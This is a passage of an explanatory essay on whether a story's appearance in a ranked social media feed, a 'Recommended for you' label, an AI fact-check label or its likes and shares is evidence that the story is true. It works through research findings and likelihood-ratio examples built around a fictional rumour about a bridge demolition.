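*Selection neglect* is the error of treating a selected sample as if it were complete or random. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied it in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the numbers, chosen to suit the guess. If the guess was "above", it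 showed all the remaining numbers above 100, adding low ones only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

In one round, participants first saw 150, and nearly everyone who sees a high number guesses "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and hid two numbers. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must both have been below 100, or the computer would have shown them, and the numbers below 100 average 70. Counting each hidden number as 70 brings the estimate to 110, the correct answer. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw the same four numbers and two 70s in place of the hidden ones.

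Across this version of the experiment and two close variants, 60% of participants most often either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or averaged the numbers on the screen. Among participants who followed any one rule with some consistency, 87% followed one of these two. Telling participants the right answer after each of six practice tasks did not reduce neglect of the hidden numbers.

Enke then tested whether people were unable to make the correction or had not thought of it. When the computer hid numbers at random, leaving no selection to correct for, many people still averaged only the visible ones. When he made the visible numbers harder to add up, neglect of the hidden ones increased, although correcting for them was no harder. A short on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half. These results suggest that many participants never thought of the hidden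 numbers.

Enke gives Facebook's feed as an example of the problem, though his participants estimated averages and did not judge whether news was true. Unlike the woman, they knew the selection rule, which made their task easier in one respect. A feed also leaves no gap where a missing post would have been, so nothing on her screen serves the purpose of the reminder. But she knows things about her city that can contradict the feed, whereas Enke's participants had only the numbers.

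#### The same week on two feeds

Different Twitter accounts saw sharply different feeds during the 2022 US midterm elections. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) set up automated accounts that followed other users but never liked, posted or replied. Each account first followed one Senate candidate, then added others over the next few weeks. From 2 to 25 November, 18 accounts logged in twice a day and recorded the first 50 posts in the ranked feed and the first 50 in the *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts.

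The researchers looked for posts about 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about how the election was run, such as the claim that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen invalidates it. At least one such rumour appeared in 28% of ranked-feed sessions for accounts that mostly followed right-leaning users, and in 0.4% for accounts that mostly followed left-leaning users. On the chronological feeds, the figures were 14% and 2.5%, so much of the difference came from whom the accounts followed. If a person reasoned "I keep seeing reports of fraud, so there must be something in it", their evidence would have depended mainly on which accounts they followed.

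### "If it were true, I would have seen it"

Now suppose the woman hears about the demolition from a friend and has seen nothing about it in her feed. She thinks she would have seen it by now if the city were really knocking down Mill Bridge, so she dismisses the rumour.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg gave an essay on this inference the title *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a philosophy paper in the journal *Episteme*, sets out five conditions that Goldberg thinks a belief of this kind must meet to count as knowledge, along with a further one to exclude beliefs that are right by luck. Applied to the bridge, the five are:

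- Some source, such as a local newspaper, reports on matters like this.
- It reliably finds out about them and publishes what it finds.
- Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
- The woman has not come across any report.
- She would have come across a report if there had been one.

The *Episteme* paper gives one case where the inference works and one where it fails. A woman in Manhattan overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and rejects it, because the *New York Times* would have reported it and she would have seen it. A white factory worker in 1980s Detroit hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers without cause and rejects it because he has not read it in the *Detroit Free Press*. His reasoning has the same form, but the rumour is true, and racial injustice has kept such reports from reaching him.

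In those cases, the doubt is about what newspapers cover. A ranked feed adds doubt about the last condition, because the newspaper may have published the story without the feed showing it to her.

#### What silence is worth

The likelihood ratio also applies when the feed doesn't show the story, using the chance of that happening if the story is true and the chance if it is false. We can compare two imaginary feeds, assuming the friend's rumour leaves her 50% sure that the story is true.

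| | Feed that shows most news | Feed that shows little news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of showing the story if true | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of showing it if false | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of silence if true | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of silence if false | 70% | 90% |
| Ratio for silence | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Belief after silence | 12.5% | 47% |

A story's appearance in a feed can be useful evidence that it is true, even when its absence would be almost no evidence that it is false. On the feed that shows most news, the story's absence is strong evidence against the rumour, and she is right to dismiss it. On the other feed, its absence should barely change her belief. But that feed is twice as likely to show a true story as a false one, so if the story had appeared there, her belief should have risen from 50% to 67%.

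Checking the feed repeatedly helps less than it seems to. If the 20% and 10% chances applied independently on each of ten visits, not seeing the story on any of them would lower her estimate that it is true to about 24%. But if the model predicts that she is not interested in local politics, it will leave the story out for the same reason every time, and the ten visits will give her closer to one visit's worth of evidence.

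The same calculation applies to someone who thinks the app suppresses stories that embarrass the authorities. Suppose she believes it would show her 5% of such stories that are true and 20% of those that are false. She is then 1.19 times as likely (95% to 80%) to miss a story if it is true as if it is false, so not seeing it should raise her belief in it from 50% to 54%. Even if she is right about the suppression, a story's absence is only weak evidence that it is true.

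#### Facebook turns down the news

Between 2021 and 2024, not seeing a story on Facebook became less informative about whether it was true. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, and the almost 7.9 billion reactions to them. They used reactions as a stand-in for visibility, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

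Reactions per post by news organisations on Facebook fell by about 78% from 2021 to 2024. Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would test showing less political and civic content, and it extended the policy over the next two years. The news organisations kept posting at about the same rate. Meanwhile, reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as shops and sports leagues, rose, and the number of American Facebook users stayed fairly steady. A general loss of interest in Facebook therefore can't explain the fall, and the timing of the fall fits the policy changes.

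The 78% fall is in reactions rather than views, so it is only a rough measure of how much less news people saw. If a hypothetical feed shows 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones, a reader who thinks a story is 50% likely to be true should lower that to about 38% when it doesn't appear. If both rates fall by 78%, to 11% and 4.4%, the reader should lower it only to 48%. In both cases the feed is 2.5 times as likely to show a true story as a false one, so a story that does appear is equally strong evidence of its truth.

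A user who had learned in 2020 that big stories always turned up on Facebook could no longer rely on that by 2023, but would have seen no sign of the change on the screen. In January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced the end of the policy, and average reactions to news posts nearly doubled from their late-2024 level.

### Do real feeds favour true stories?

No study has measured exactly how likely a feed is to show a true story compared with a false one. Researchers rarely know which of millions of posts are true. Most instead judge the website a post links to, and some measure other qualities, such as anger, that may go along with falsehood.

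#### Links to unreliable sites

Duskin and colleagues also checked the links in their accounts' feeds against a list of unreliable sites. The last column of this table gives the likelihood ratio for reliable sites, calculated from their percentages with the chronological feed as the baseline. A ratio below 1 means the ranking shifted the mix of links towards unreliable sites.

| Accounts that mostly followed | Unreliable share of links, ranked feed | Unreliable share of links, chronological feed | Ratio |
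|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users | 9.0% | 3.8% | 0.4 |
| A mixture | 20.0% | 11.0% | 0.5 |
| Right-leaning users | 29.3% | 31.5% | 1.1 |

For the mixed and left-leaning accounts, the ranking favoured unreliable sites even more than the imaginary feed with its 2% and 3% did. If a ratio of 0.5 held for true and false stories as well as for reliable and unreliable sites, the woman's 60% should fall to 43%. For the right-leaning accounts, the ratio is so close to 1 that her 60% should barely change. The figure for the left-leaning accounts is shaky because it depends on only 14 unreliable links.

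Yet all three groups saw fewer unreliable links in the ranked feed, which contained far fewer links of any kind. For the mixed accounts, links fell from 24% of posts to 6%, with unreliable links falling by half and reliable ones by about three-quarters. A person could therefore see fewer unreliable links in the ranked feed and still have less reason to trust any particular link there.

Election rumours followed a similar pattern for the right-leaning accounts, appearing in twice as many of their sessions on the ranked feed as on the chronological one. The overall share of election posts did not detectably change.

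Since the accounts never clicked on anything, the figures show how the ranking handled a list of followed users, not what it would do after years of learning someone's habits. Earlier audits that Duskin and colleagues review also had conflicting results. One found that Twitter's ranking led people to slightly more trustworthy news sources. In a large experiment on Facebook during the 2020 election, the ranked feed contained a smaller proportion of untrustworthy content than a chronological one, though a later analysis suggested that temporary emergency measures may have been the reason. The ratio probably depends on the platform and the year.

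On Facebook, the ratio changed with company policy. Talaga and colleagues sorted their 40 news organisations into low, medium and high quality. Around presidential elections, posts from low-quality outlets drew the most reactions and posts from high-quality outlets the fewest. While Facebook was showing users less news, reactions to all three groups fell to similar levels. When it stopped, reactions recovered only for the low- and medium-quality outlets. If reactions tracked visibility, the ratio for high-quality outlets was below 1 around elections, near 1 during the policy and below 1 again in early 2025. But part of the difference may arise because readers react more to low-quality stories even when they don't see them more often.

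#### Reliable sites and true claims on X

The most recent evidence is the September 2026 paper in which Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking. Besides running simulations, they looked at how many *impressions*, or appearances on a screen, 18,884 posts from the 2024 election had received on X. On average, posts linking to low-credibility sites got about a third as many as posts linking to high-credibility ones.

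Of all the evidence, this comes closest to the imaginary feed with 4% and 1%. Posts linking to high-credibility sites made up about 56% of the posts in the comparison and received about 79% of the impressions, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a ratio of 3. This is consistent with the question in the paper's title, why misinformation spreads faster, because Li and Gao argue only that low-credibility posts get more exposure than they would under a better scoring rule, not that they get more than reliable posts do.

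The woman can't use the ratio of 3 as it stands, because much of it probably comes from the outlets' fame. Mainstream newspapers have many followers, so their stories would reach more people under any ranking. When Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement, their rebuilt formula gave those linking to high-credibility sites an average score of 4.42, against 3.94 for the others. That ratio is only about 1.1, which would raise her confidence from 60% to 63%.

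The ratio is also limited to websites on one of two lists, and only about 2% of the posts in the collection linked to any of them. A reader who recognises a listed site already has most of the information in the ratio. The woman has never heard of her outlet. It is probably on neither list, in which case the figures do not cover it.

Li and Gao also tested individual claims. They had proposed a "gate", a change to the scoring that holds back posts when the model predicts few replies and quotes, and hoped it would push misleading claims down the feed. On 400 posts that a language model had rated for accuracy, the gate pushed the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. To check this against human judgements, they took 851 posts with Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers on X write and rate. Nearly all the notes called the post misleading. These posts depended less on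 likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the gate would again have pushed them down slightly less.

Some researchers conclude that engagement predictions carry little information about whether a claim is true. This supports treating the feed as one that favours neither true nor false claims, so a reader who thought a claim was 60% likely to be true should stay at 60% after seeing it there.

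The result also suggests why changing the weights is unlikely to help her. If the predictions contain almost no information about truth, a weighted sum of them will not contain much more. In the simulation, nearly three-quarters of 2,083 sets of weights worsened the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sites, and the weights that X published in August 2026 left it about the same as the 2023 weights did.

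#### Anger

Engagement ranking selects partly for anger. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten posts from each of 806 users' ranked Twitter feeds and the ten newest posts from the accounts each user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then rated the posts in random order, without knowing which feed each had come from.

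The ranked posts were angrier than the newest ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread in ratings). Among political posts the gap was 0.75, and the ranked ones were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side. People said they liked the ranked posts slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

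Milli and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their results do not directly support any of the three ratios. They would imply a ratio below 1 if false stories are more infuriating than true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of false political stories and 20% of true ones are infuriating, and that the feed shows 3% of infuriating stories and 1% of calm ones. It then shows 1.4% of the true stories and 1.8% of the false ones, a ratio of 0.78, and the woman's 60% should become 54%. Being shown a story is only weak evidence against it, even when the feed triples the chances of infuriating stories, because many true stories are infuriating too.

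The researchers also built each person an alternative feed of the ten posts they most wanted to see from the same set. These feeds contained less anger and fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make agreement in the feed an even less reliable guide to the world.

#### Ranking by credibility

A feed designed for the purpose could give readers better evidence of whether a story is true. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) proposes reordering a platform's finished feed, which a browser extension could do without access to the platform's formula. The paper builds on earlier research suggesting that a story's credibility has little effect on whether people share it. If so, a feed ranked on predicted shares would show true and false stories at similar rates, giving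 a ratio near 1.

Bayiz and colleagues give each post a credibility score, the estimated chance that a human rater would call it not misleading. Their method then looks for an order that puts credible posts near the top without moving posts far from where the platform had placed them, and one setting controls the trade-off. They tested it on posts from X and report that the results came within 7% of the best possible balance between the two aims.

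The effect on the woman's reasoning depends on how far posts move. Bayiz and colleagues assume that a reader has a fixed chance of stopping at each post. If that chance is 20% and the false bridge story sits directly above an accurate story, she is 0.8 times as likely to reach the accurate one as the false one. Swapping them raises the ratio to 1.25. The accurate story would have to be six or seven places higher than the false one to reach the ratio of 4 from the table of imaginary feeds. A setting that kept close to the platform's order would rarely move posts that far.

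A ratio above 1 also requires credibility scores that tend to be higher for true stories than for false ones. For posts with many Community Notes, the scores come mainly from people. Most posts have fewer than ten notes, so the method adds a label from a language model that compares the post with news articles on the same subject. A story posted an hour ago about a local bridge would have no notes, so its score would depend entirely on that label. If the system could find only the article about Mill Bridge that the woman had just seen, it would be comparing the story with itself.

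## Do people believe a story more when an algorithm picked it?

A story's appearance in a feed is usually weak evidence that it is true, but people may give it more weight than that. The woman on the bus could take the grey "Recommended for you" label above the bridge story as an endorsement. She might reason that software has no stake in the council's politics, and that a story it chose out of millions probably has some truth to it.

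Readers who believe a story more because an algorithm picked it are relying on the *machine heuristic*, the mental shortcut that a machine's choice is objective and therefore trustworthy. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) lists it among many shortcuts that a website's features can trigger. In Sundar's account, a cue such as a label saying that an algorithm picked the story brings a rule of thumb to mind, which the reader uses to judge the story's quality and, from that, its credibility. Readers sometimes do this deliberately, but more often they don't notice, and if asked why they believe the story, they can say only that it seems believable.

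Other shortcuts could also influence how the woman judges a story in her feed. The *authority heuristic* leads people to trust what an expert or official source endorses, and a professional editor's choice can trigger it. The *homophily heuristic* leads them to trust information from people they see as similar to themselves, such as a former colleague. The bridge story carries an outlet's name, a colleague's repost and a recommendation label, so nobody could tell from the woman's reaction which shortcut she had used, if any.

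The weak step in the machine heuristic is the inference from "objective" to "trustworthy". If a lottery machine picked the posts on her phone at random, it would be impartial, but it would pick true and false stories at the same rate, so her 60% confidence in the bridge story should stay at 60%. Impartial selection removes one reason for doubt, that an editor might be pushing a political line, but it isn't evidence that a story is true.

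### Changing only the selector

Experimenters can separate the shortcuts by giving everyone the same stories and telling randomly assigned groups that different selectors chose them. If the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be what people infer from the selector.

Sundar and Nass (2001), in *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, tested this with 48 people, who all read the same six stories through an online news service. They told one group that news editors had chosen the stories, another that the computer terminal had, and a third that other users had. A fourth group did a sham selection task that led them to believe they had picked the stories themselves. After each story, everyone filled in a paper questionnaire.

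| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Liking | Stories did better when credited to other users than to editors or to the reader |
| Quality | Other users beat editors and the reader; the computer also beat editors |
| Newsworthiness | Other users beat the reader |
| Believability, accuracy, fairness and objectivity | Similar ratings whoever had chosen the stories |

Only the last row bears on truth. It comes from The Conversation's *Why do we fall for fake news*, in which Sundar recalled that the result surprised the researchers. He later suggested that the machine heuristic was probably why people preferred the computer's selections to the editors', but they thought those stories were better without finding them any more believable.

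The experiment is also too small to settle the question. With about 12 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a change of label. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on believability.

### Fairness and satisfaction

Later studies with more participants have mostly measured what users think of algorithms that select news, which is easier to measure than how those algorithms affect what users believe.

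Wojcieszak and colleagues (2021), in *Can AI enhance people's support for online moderation*, ran six experiments with 6,728 people in the United States, Spain and Poland. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before seeing the results. They expected people to view AI, or a human assisted by AI, more favourably than a human alone. Instead, participants saw humans as more just than AI in every kind of task except recommending news.

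The exception fits the machine heuristic, since people may suspect that a human choosing news is biased. But a fair selector can still pass on false stories. In another test, which comes closer to measuring belief, Wojcieszak and colleagues showed people political information that went against their views and varied whether it came from an AI, a human or a human with AI assistance. People were no more open to it when it came from the AI. This suggests that if the woman strongly supports the mayor, the "Recommended for you" label would do little to make her accept a story that embarrasses him.

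A year later, Oh and Park (2022), in *Are You Aware of What You Are Watching?*, reported an experiment that deliberately included bad recommendations. Their 89 South Korean participants used a copy of YouTube's interface. A loading page showed either a human or a machine editor, and a matching recorded voice, natural or synthetic, announced that a list of videos was coming. Everyone then got the same 14 videos, seven of which broke YouTube's rules with content such as hate speech, fake news and instructions for 3D-printing guns.

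On a seven-point scale, people rated the machine recommender 4.18 on average and the human one 3.62, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The survey questions covered whether people were satisfied with the system, found it useful, thought it was a good idea, and would miss it. None of the questions were about whether the videos were true, so a participant could have thought the fake news absurd and still liked the recommender.

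Oh and Park also asked people how far they agreed with statements such as that machines are more objective than humans, which is close to a direct measure of the machine heuristic. They predicted that people who agreed most would like the machine's recommendations most, but found the reverse. Their explanation is that these people expected the machine to know their tastes and were disappointed, because the researchers had fixed the list in advance. That is plausible, but the measure was weak because answers to its three questions were only loosely consistent. Their reliability score was 0.56, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

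Trust in the news media also shapes how people see automated selection. In July 2019, Araujo, Brosius and colleagues (2023), in *Humans vs. AI*, surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries. Those who trusted the media more were more negative about AI recommending or writing news, while those who trusted public institutions more were more positive about AI recommendations. Right-leaning respondents were more favourable to AI in news than left-leaning ones. The researchers had also expected people far from the political centre to welcome AI as a way around hostile editors, but these respondents were more negative than centrists.

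Algorithms may therefore appeal to people partly because they are not journalists. Someone who distrusts the local newspaper could find the bridge story more credible because software chose it, while a loyal subscriber could find it less credible for the same reason. An experiment that averaged their responses would show no effect.

### People who expect the news to find them

People with a strong *news-finds-me perception*, which came up in the interviews with British news avoiders, are one group that might rely on the algorithm. In *When We Think “News Will Find Me”*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether this perception changes how people respond to different selectors. One of the researchers, Homero Gil de Zúñiga, had measured the perception in his 2017 study.

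The preregistered experiment had 244 participants. They first answered a questionnaire that measured the perception on a standard scale. They then built a profile on a mock news site, the *Daily Times*, interacted with its stories, and answered questions about the experience. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the site that credited its recommendations to news editors, social media friends or an algorithm. All three versions showed the same stories.

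Across all participants, editors were the most trusted selectors, probably because people saw them as more authoritative. Among people high in the perception, the algorithm gained trust by triggering the machine heuristic. These people also considered friends and algorithms as authoritative as journalists and editors. Participants in general tended to act on stories picked by an algorithm before reading them.

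The universities' press offices summarised this differently. Penn State's *‘News will find me’ mindset makes people trust algorithms and online networks* states the main finding in its title and quotes Gil de Zúñiga on "a flattening of authority". The University of Florida's *New study suggests that perceptions of trust may be shaped by our …* says the perception has "a minimal effect on trust", since even people who hold it tend to trust editors more.

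Averaging can explain some of the difference. Suppose, with invented ratings out of seven, that two-thirds of participants give editor-picked stories 5.0 and algorithm-picked ones 4.4, while the remaining third, who expect the news to find them, give both 5.0. Editor-picked stories then average 0.4 higher overall. One summary could report that people still prefer editors, and another that a third of people can't see the difference. This doesn't settle the conflict over whether people who strongly expect the news to find them still prefer editors. The researchers' abstract supports Penn State on authority, and neither press release gives the size of any gap.

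#### How much 244 people can show

Splitting 244 people among three selectors leaves about 81 in each group. By the same 80% convention, a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. With a difference of 0.44, a randomly chosen person from the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than one from the lower-rating group about 62% of the time.

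*How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (2026), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, puts the average effect of cues such as an expert source or a like count at 0.31 standard deviations. Cues of expertise or authority had more influence than likes and shares. An experiment with 81 people per group would detect an effect of 0.31 only about half the time.

The finding about the news-finds-me perception takes more data to establish than a difference between selectors, because it concerns whether the gap between editors and algorithms is smaller for some people than for others. If the researchers had split each group into a high half and a low half, they could have reliably detected a change in the gap only if it was at least about 0.88 standard deviations. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large estimates reach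 statistical significance.

The claim that people high in the perception rate algorithms just as authoritative as editors is even harder to establish, because a study can miss a gap that exists. If a third of the participants were high in the perception, there would have been about 27 of them per selector, and a comparison that small would miss a real gap of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The gap probably narrows for these people, but it may not close.

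The researchers also did not assign participants to expect that the news would find them. People who expect this may also be younger, less attached to newspapers, or more trusting in general, and any of these could be why they trust algorithms. The machine heuristic explanation has a similar weakness, because it rests on a link between what participants thought about machines and how far they trusted the selector. A person who already trusted the selector for another reason might well have agreed afterwards that machines are objective. The name *Daily Times* also sounds like a newspaper's, which may have given a little authority to all three versions of the site.

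#### Acting before reading

According to the University of Florida, people engaged more with stories when an algorithm had recommended them and scrutinised them less before doing so. This behaviour may matter more than the trust ratings. The pattern held for most participants and was strongest among those high in the perception. Sun and her colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that people may see others discussing a story as an invitation to join in.

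If the woman replies "Typical!" under the bridge story without opening it, she doesn't necessarily believe it and may just be annoyed with the council. But engagement-based ranking systems learn from replies like hers, and other users will see her reply under the post. Her former colleague may also have reposted the story without reading it, and that repost makes the story look more credible to her.

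### Choosing, writing and vouching

An algorithm can choose a news story, write it, or tell readers whether it is accurate, though researchers often discuss trust in algorithms as a single attitude. Editors do all three, or oversee people who do, so "an editor picked this" reasonably suggests that somebody checked the story. A feed's ranking software only chooses stories. The machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective or accurate than people, could mislead readers into thinking the software has also checked them.

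Evidence about one use of AI in news, such as writing stories, doesn't transfer easily to another, such as selecting them. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026) reviewed 47 studies, of which 28 reported whether crediting a story to AI rather than to a journalist changed its credibility. Most of the 28 found no effect, or an effect only under some conditions. In *Can AI-attributed news challenge partisan news selection* (2025), 2,011 Americans evaluated news from sources whose features the researchers varied. They rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the other political side, on both trust and willingness to read it.

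This differs greatly from the idea that people see machines as neutral arbiters. It also shows how much the wording of a label matters. The woman can still credit a story marked "Recommended for you" to human reporters because the outlet's name is still there, but "Written by AI" would mean that perhaps no reporters were involved.

#### Who checks the facts

A fact-check label from software indicates whether a story is true, which the story's position in a feed does not. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State with 291 Americans, again led by Mengqi Liao. The researchers selected six headlines of varying credibility and displayed them as social media posts in an app they had built. Labels attributed some posts' fact-checks to an AI system and others to human fact-checkers. Some participants saw evidence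 that contradicted a post, others saw a note about its suspicious wording, and others got a verdict with no explanation.

Overall, participants trusted the AI and the humans about equally. They assumed the AI was objective and accurate but distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and these two stereotypes offset each other. They trusted AI more for picking out telltale wording and humans more for piecing together evidence from several sources. They also preferred an explanation to none.

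Liao suggests that this is why studies comparing AI with human fact-checkers have had inconsistent results. The same may apply to studies of selectors. If the words "chosen by an algorithm" make one reader think of impartiality and another of a machine that lacks judgment, small changes in wording or in who takes part could raise or lower average trust. The theory can explain almost any result, so it is testable only if researchers measure both stereotypes and check whether each pushes trust in the direction the theory predicts.

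#### AI labels against media ratings

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people each rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw no label, and another saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline. A third saw ratings from Ground News, a service that classifies news by political leaning, and a fourth saw the same ratings reversed. The researchers also varied the numbers of likes, shares and comments, which had no detectable effect on accuracy ratings.

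Despite the paper's title, the Ground News ratings raised perceived accuracy the most on average, with ChatGPT close behind. ChatGPT's assessments were more consistent, raising ratings by similar amounts across the political groups. The Ground News ratings worked well when a headline suited the reader's politics and poorly when it didn't, and they persuaded conservatives less than liberals or moderates.

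Ground News described a headline's political slant while ChatGPT judged its accuracy, so the two aren't quite comparable. Since a true headline can lean left, it is odd that a slant rating raised perceived accuracy at all. The increase suggests that people may find a headline more believable merely because it carries an official-looking label, which would not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

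People gave their highest ratings to headlines that ChatGPT labeled accurate and their lowest to those it labeled inaccurate. Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with the labels, because ChatGPT was judging real headlines, and those it labeled inaccurate may have looked less believable to begin with.

#### Following a wrong verdict

Researchers can measure how far a label misleads people only if they know which stories are true. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators on the Detection and Spread*, used 20 true and 20 false stories about COVID-19. Each participant reviewed ten. They judged whether each story was real or fake, saw the verdicts of everyone who had reviewed it before them, then gave a final verdict and estimated how likely they were to share it. Some participants also saw an AI model's prediction, either before or after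 they had formed their own judgment.

In this experiment and a more realistic replication, people shifted their judgments towards the AI's prediction whether it was right or wrong. Correct predictions made them better at detecting false news, and incorrect ones made them worse. Their willingness to share either kind of story barely changed.

Following a wrong label can be reasonable, since a person who relies on a usually accurate source will sometimes be wrong along with it. How far to follow a label depends on its accuracy and can be calculated using the likelihood ratio. The table starts from the woman's 60% confidence in the bridge story and assumes that the AI is equally accurate on true and false stories.

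| How often the AI is right | Her belief if it says "true" | Her belief if it says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 55% |
| 80% | 86% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A label that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4, the same as the imaginary feed that strongly favoured true stories. On a screen, it looks the same as a label that is right only 55% of the time, which gives readers little reason to heed it.

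Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three further experiments on health headlines in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators When People Are Influenced*. In two of them the AI was always right, and in the other it was right 80% of the time for one group and 55% for another. People judging alone were right 50% to 60% of the time on most of the headlines, so the 55% AI was about as accurate as they were.

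The accurate AI improved people's judgements and, unlike in the earlier experiments, reduced their willingness to share false stories. Its mistakes misled them because they couldn't tell which of its verdicts were wrong. The main practical difference between a label and a feed position is that trust in a label may serve someone well for months, until the model gets worse or has to judge a kind of story it handles badly. Treating a feed position as a check produces an unwarranted belief straight away.

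The 2025 experiments also compared the AI's influence with an expert's. The researchers attributed one of the earlier verdicts that participants saw to an "expert", such as someone with a background in medicine. The AI influenced people more than the expert did, especially when the two disagreed. Telling participants that the expertise had been verified, rather than only claimed, made no consistent difference. The result may not apply to the bridge example, where the expert might be a named engineer whom local people know, and the AI might have no information about the council's plans.

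An AI's verdict can also reach a reader twice, once as a label and again through other people who have followed it. Lu and colleagues found that part of the AI's influence came through other people. Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time labels the bridge story "true", and four earlier readers repeat its verdict without knowing anything more. Like the copied posts about the bridge, their opinions add no evidence, so the woman's belief should stay at 86%. If she counted each opinion as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.5, she would reach 97%. Participants in the 2025 experiments appeared to allow for this, giving their peers' opinions slightly less weight when most peers agreed with the AI.

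## Do likes and shares make a story seem truer?

The woman on the bus can see that the bridge story has 2,100 likes and 640 replies. She may treat this bandwagon cue as a second reason to believe the headline, in addition to the feed having shown it to her. But the two reasons overlap. Engagement-based ranking shows a post to people who are likely to react to it, many of them do, and the feed displays the total. A provocative story therefore tends to get both a high position and a large count, whether or not it is true. If the count only reflects the popularity that put the story high in her feed, it gives her no extra reason to believe the headline.

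A like is also a poor record of belief, because people react to posts they don't think well of. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. Participants then divided ten coins among similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 final participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them any more than with low-quality ones. The researchers kept only people whose clicks and coins disagreed, so the study can't show how common such disagreement is. One participant said liking a single conspiracy theory post had brought an unwanted flood of similar ones.

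The count also leaves out everyone who saw the story and scrolled past. If 210,000 people saw it, 2,100 likes means that 1% of them liked it, and there is no similar count of those who thought it was false.

A large number of likes or shares would be evidence that a story is true if true stories reached that number more often than false ones. Li and Gao found a weak link between predicted engagement and accuracy, which suggests that the difference is small. If so, anyone who finds a story much more believable because of its likes is making a mistake.

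### The average effect

*Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?* (Wang, Chu and Huang, 2023) combined 161 effect sizes from 41 studies and found that bandwagon cues, such as likes and shares, slightly increased perceived credibility on average. The effect was stronger when the source was not an expert, and in collectivist cultures, where people tend to give more weight to the views of their group. The woman has never heard of the outlet behind the bridge story, so the likes might influence her more than they would under a story from a newspaper she knows.

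Wang and colleagues also found a stronger effect for marketing messages. That seems reasonable, since people who like a kettle may have used it, while few of the people who liked the bridge story can have seen the council's plans. The average across all topics therefore probably overstates the effect on news.

Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, found a correlation of 0.13 between endorsements by other people and perceived credibility across 85 studies of what makes information believable. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 for the credibility of the source and 0.47 for the quality of the argument. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in credibility ratings associated with each factor, which is under 2% for endorsements, 18% for the source and 22% for the argument.

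The link between endorsements and trust was also weaker in experiments than in surveys. Part of the survey correlation may therefore arise because people who already trust a piece of information are more likely to say that others endorse it.

The meta-analysis that put the average effect of credibility cues at 0.31 standard deviations, a preprint from June 2026, also reports separate effects for source cues (0.41) and for social cues such as likes and visible consensus (0.19). An effect of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the cue would rate the story higher than one who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The social category covers only eight effect sizes, though, and mixes in cues such as how recently a page was updated.

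Two other findings in the preprint suggest that the effect on ordinary users today could be even smaller. Students responded to credibility cues about twice as strongly as other people, and the effects shrank by roughly 0.02 standard deviations for each later year of publication. The researchers think users may have grown wary of numbers that bots can inflate, but the year of publication explained only about 12% of the differences between studies.

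Some of the experiments on likes and false news had only a small fraction of the roughly 460 people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19. This alone could make their results disagree. The experiments also made different comparisons. Some compared many likes with few, some compared visible counts with no counts, and one told participants directly what other people believed.

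### Many likes against few

In Fakey, an online game that imitates a social media feed, players could share, like, fact-check or skip each article. The game showed a random number of likes and shares with each article, regardless of its quality. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, analysed 19 months of play by about 8,600 people, who saw some 120,000 articles, half from low-credibility sources.

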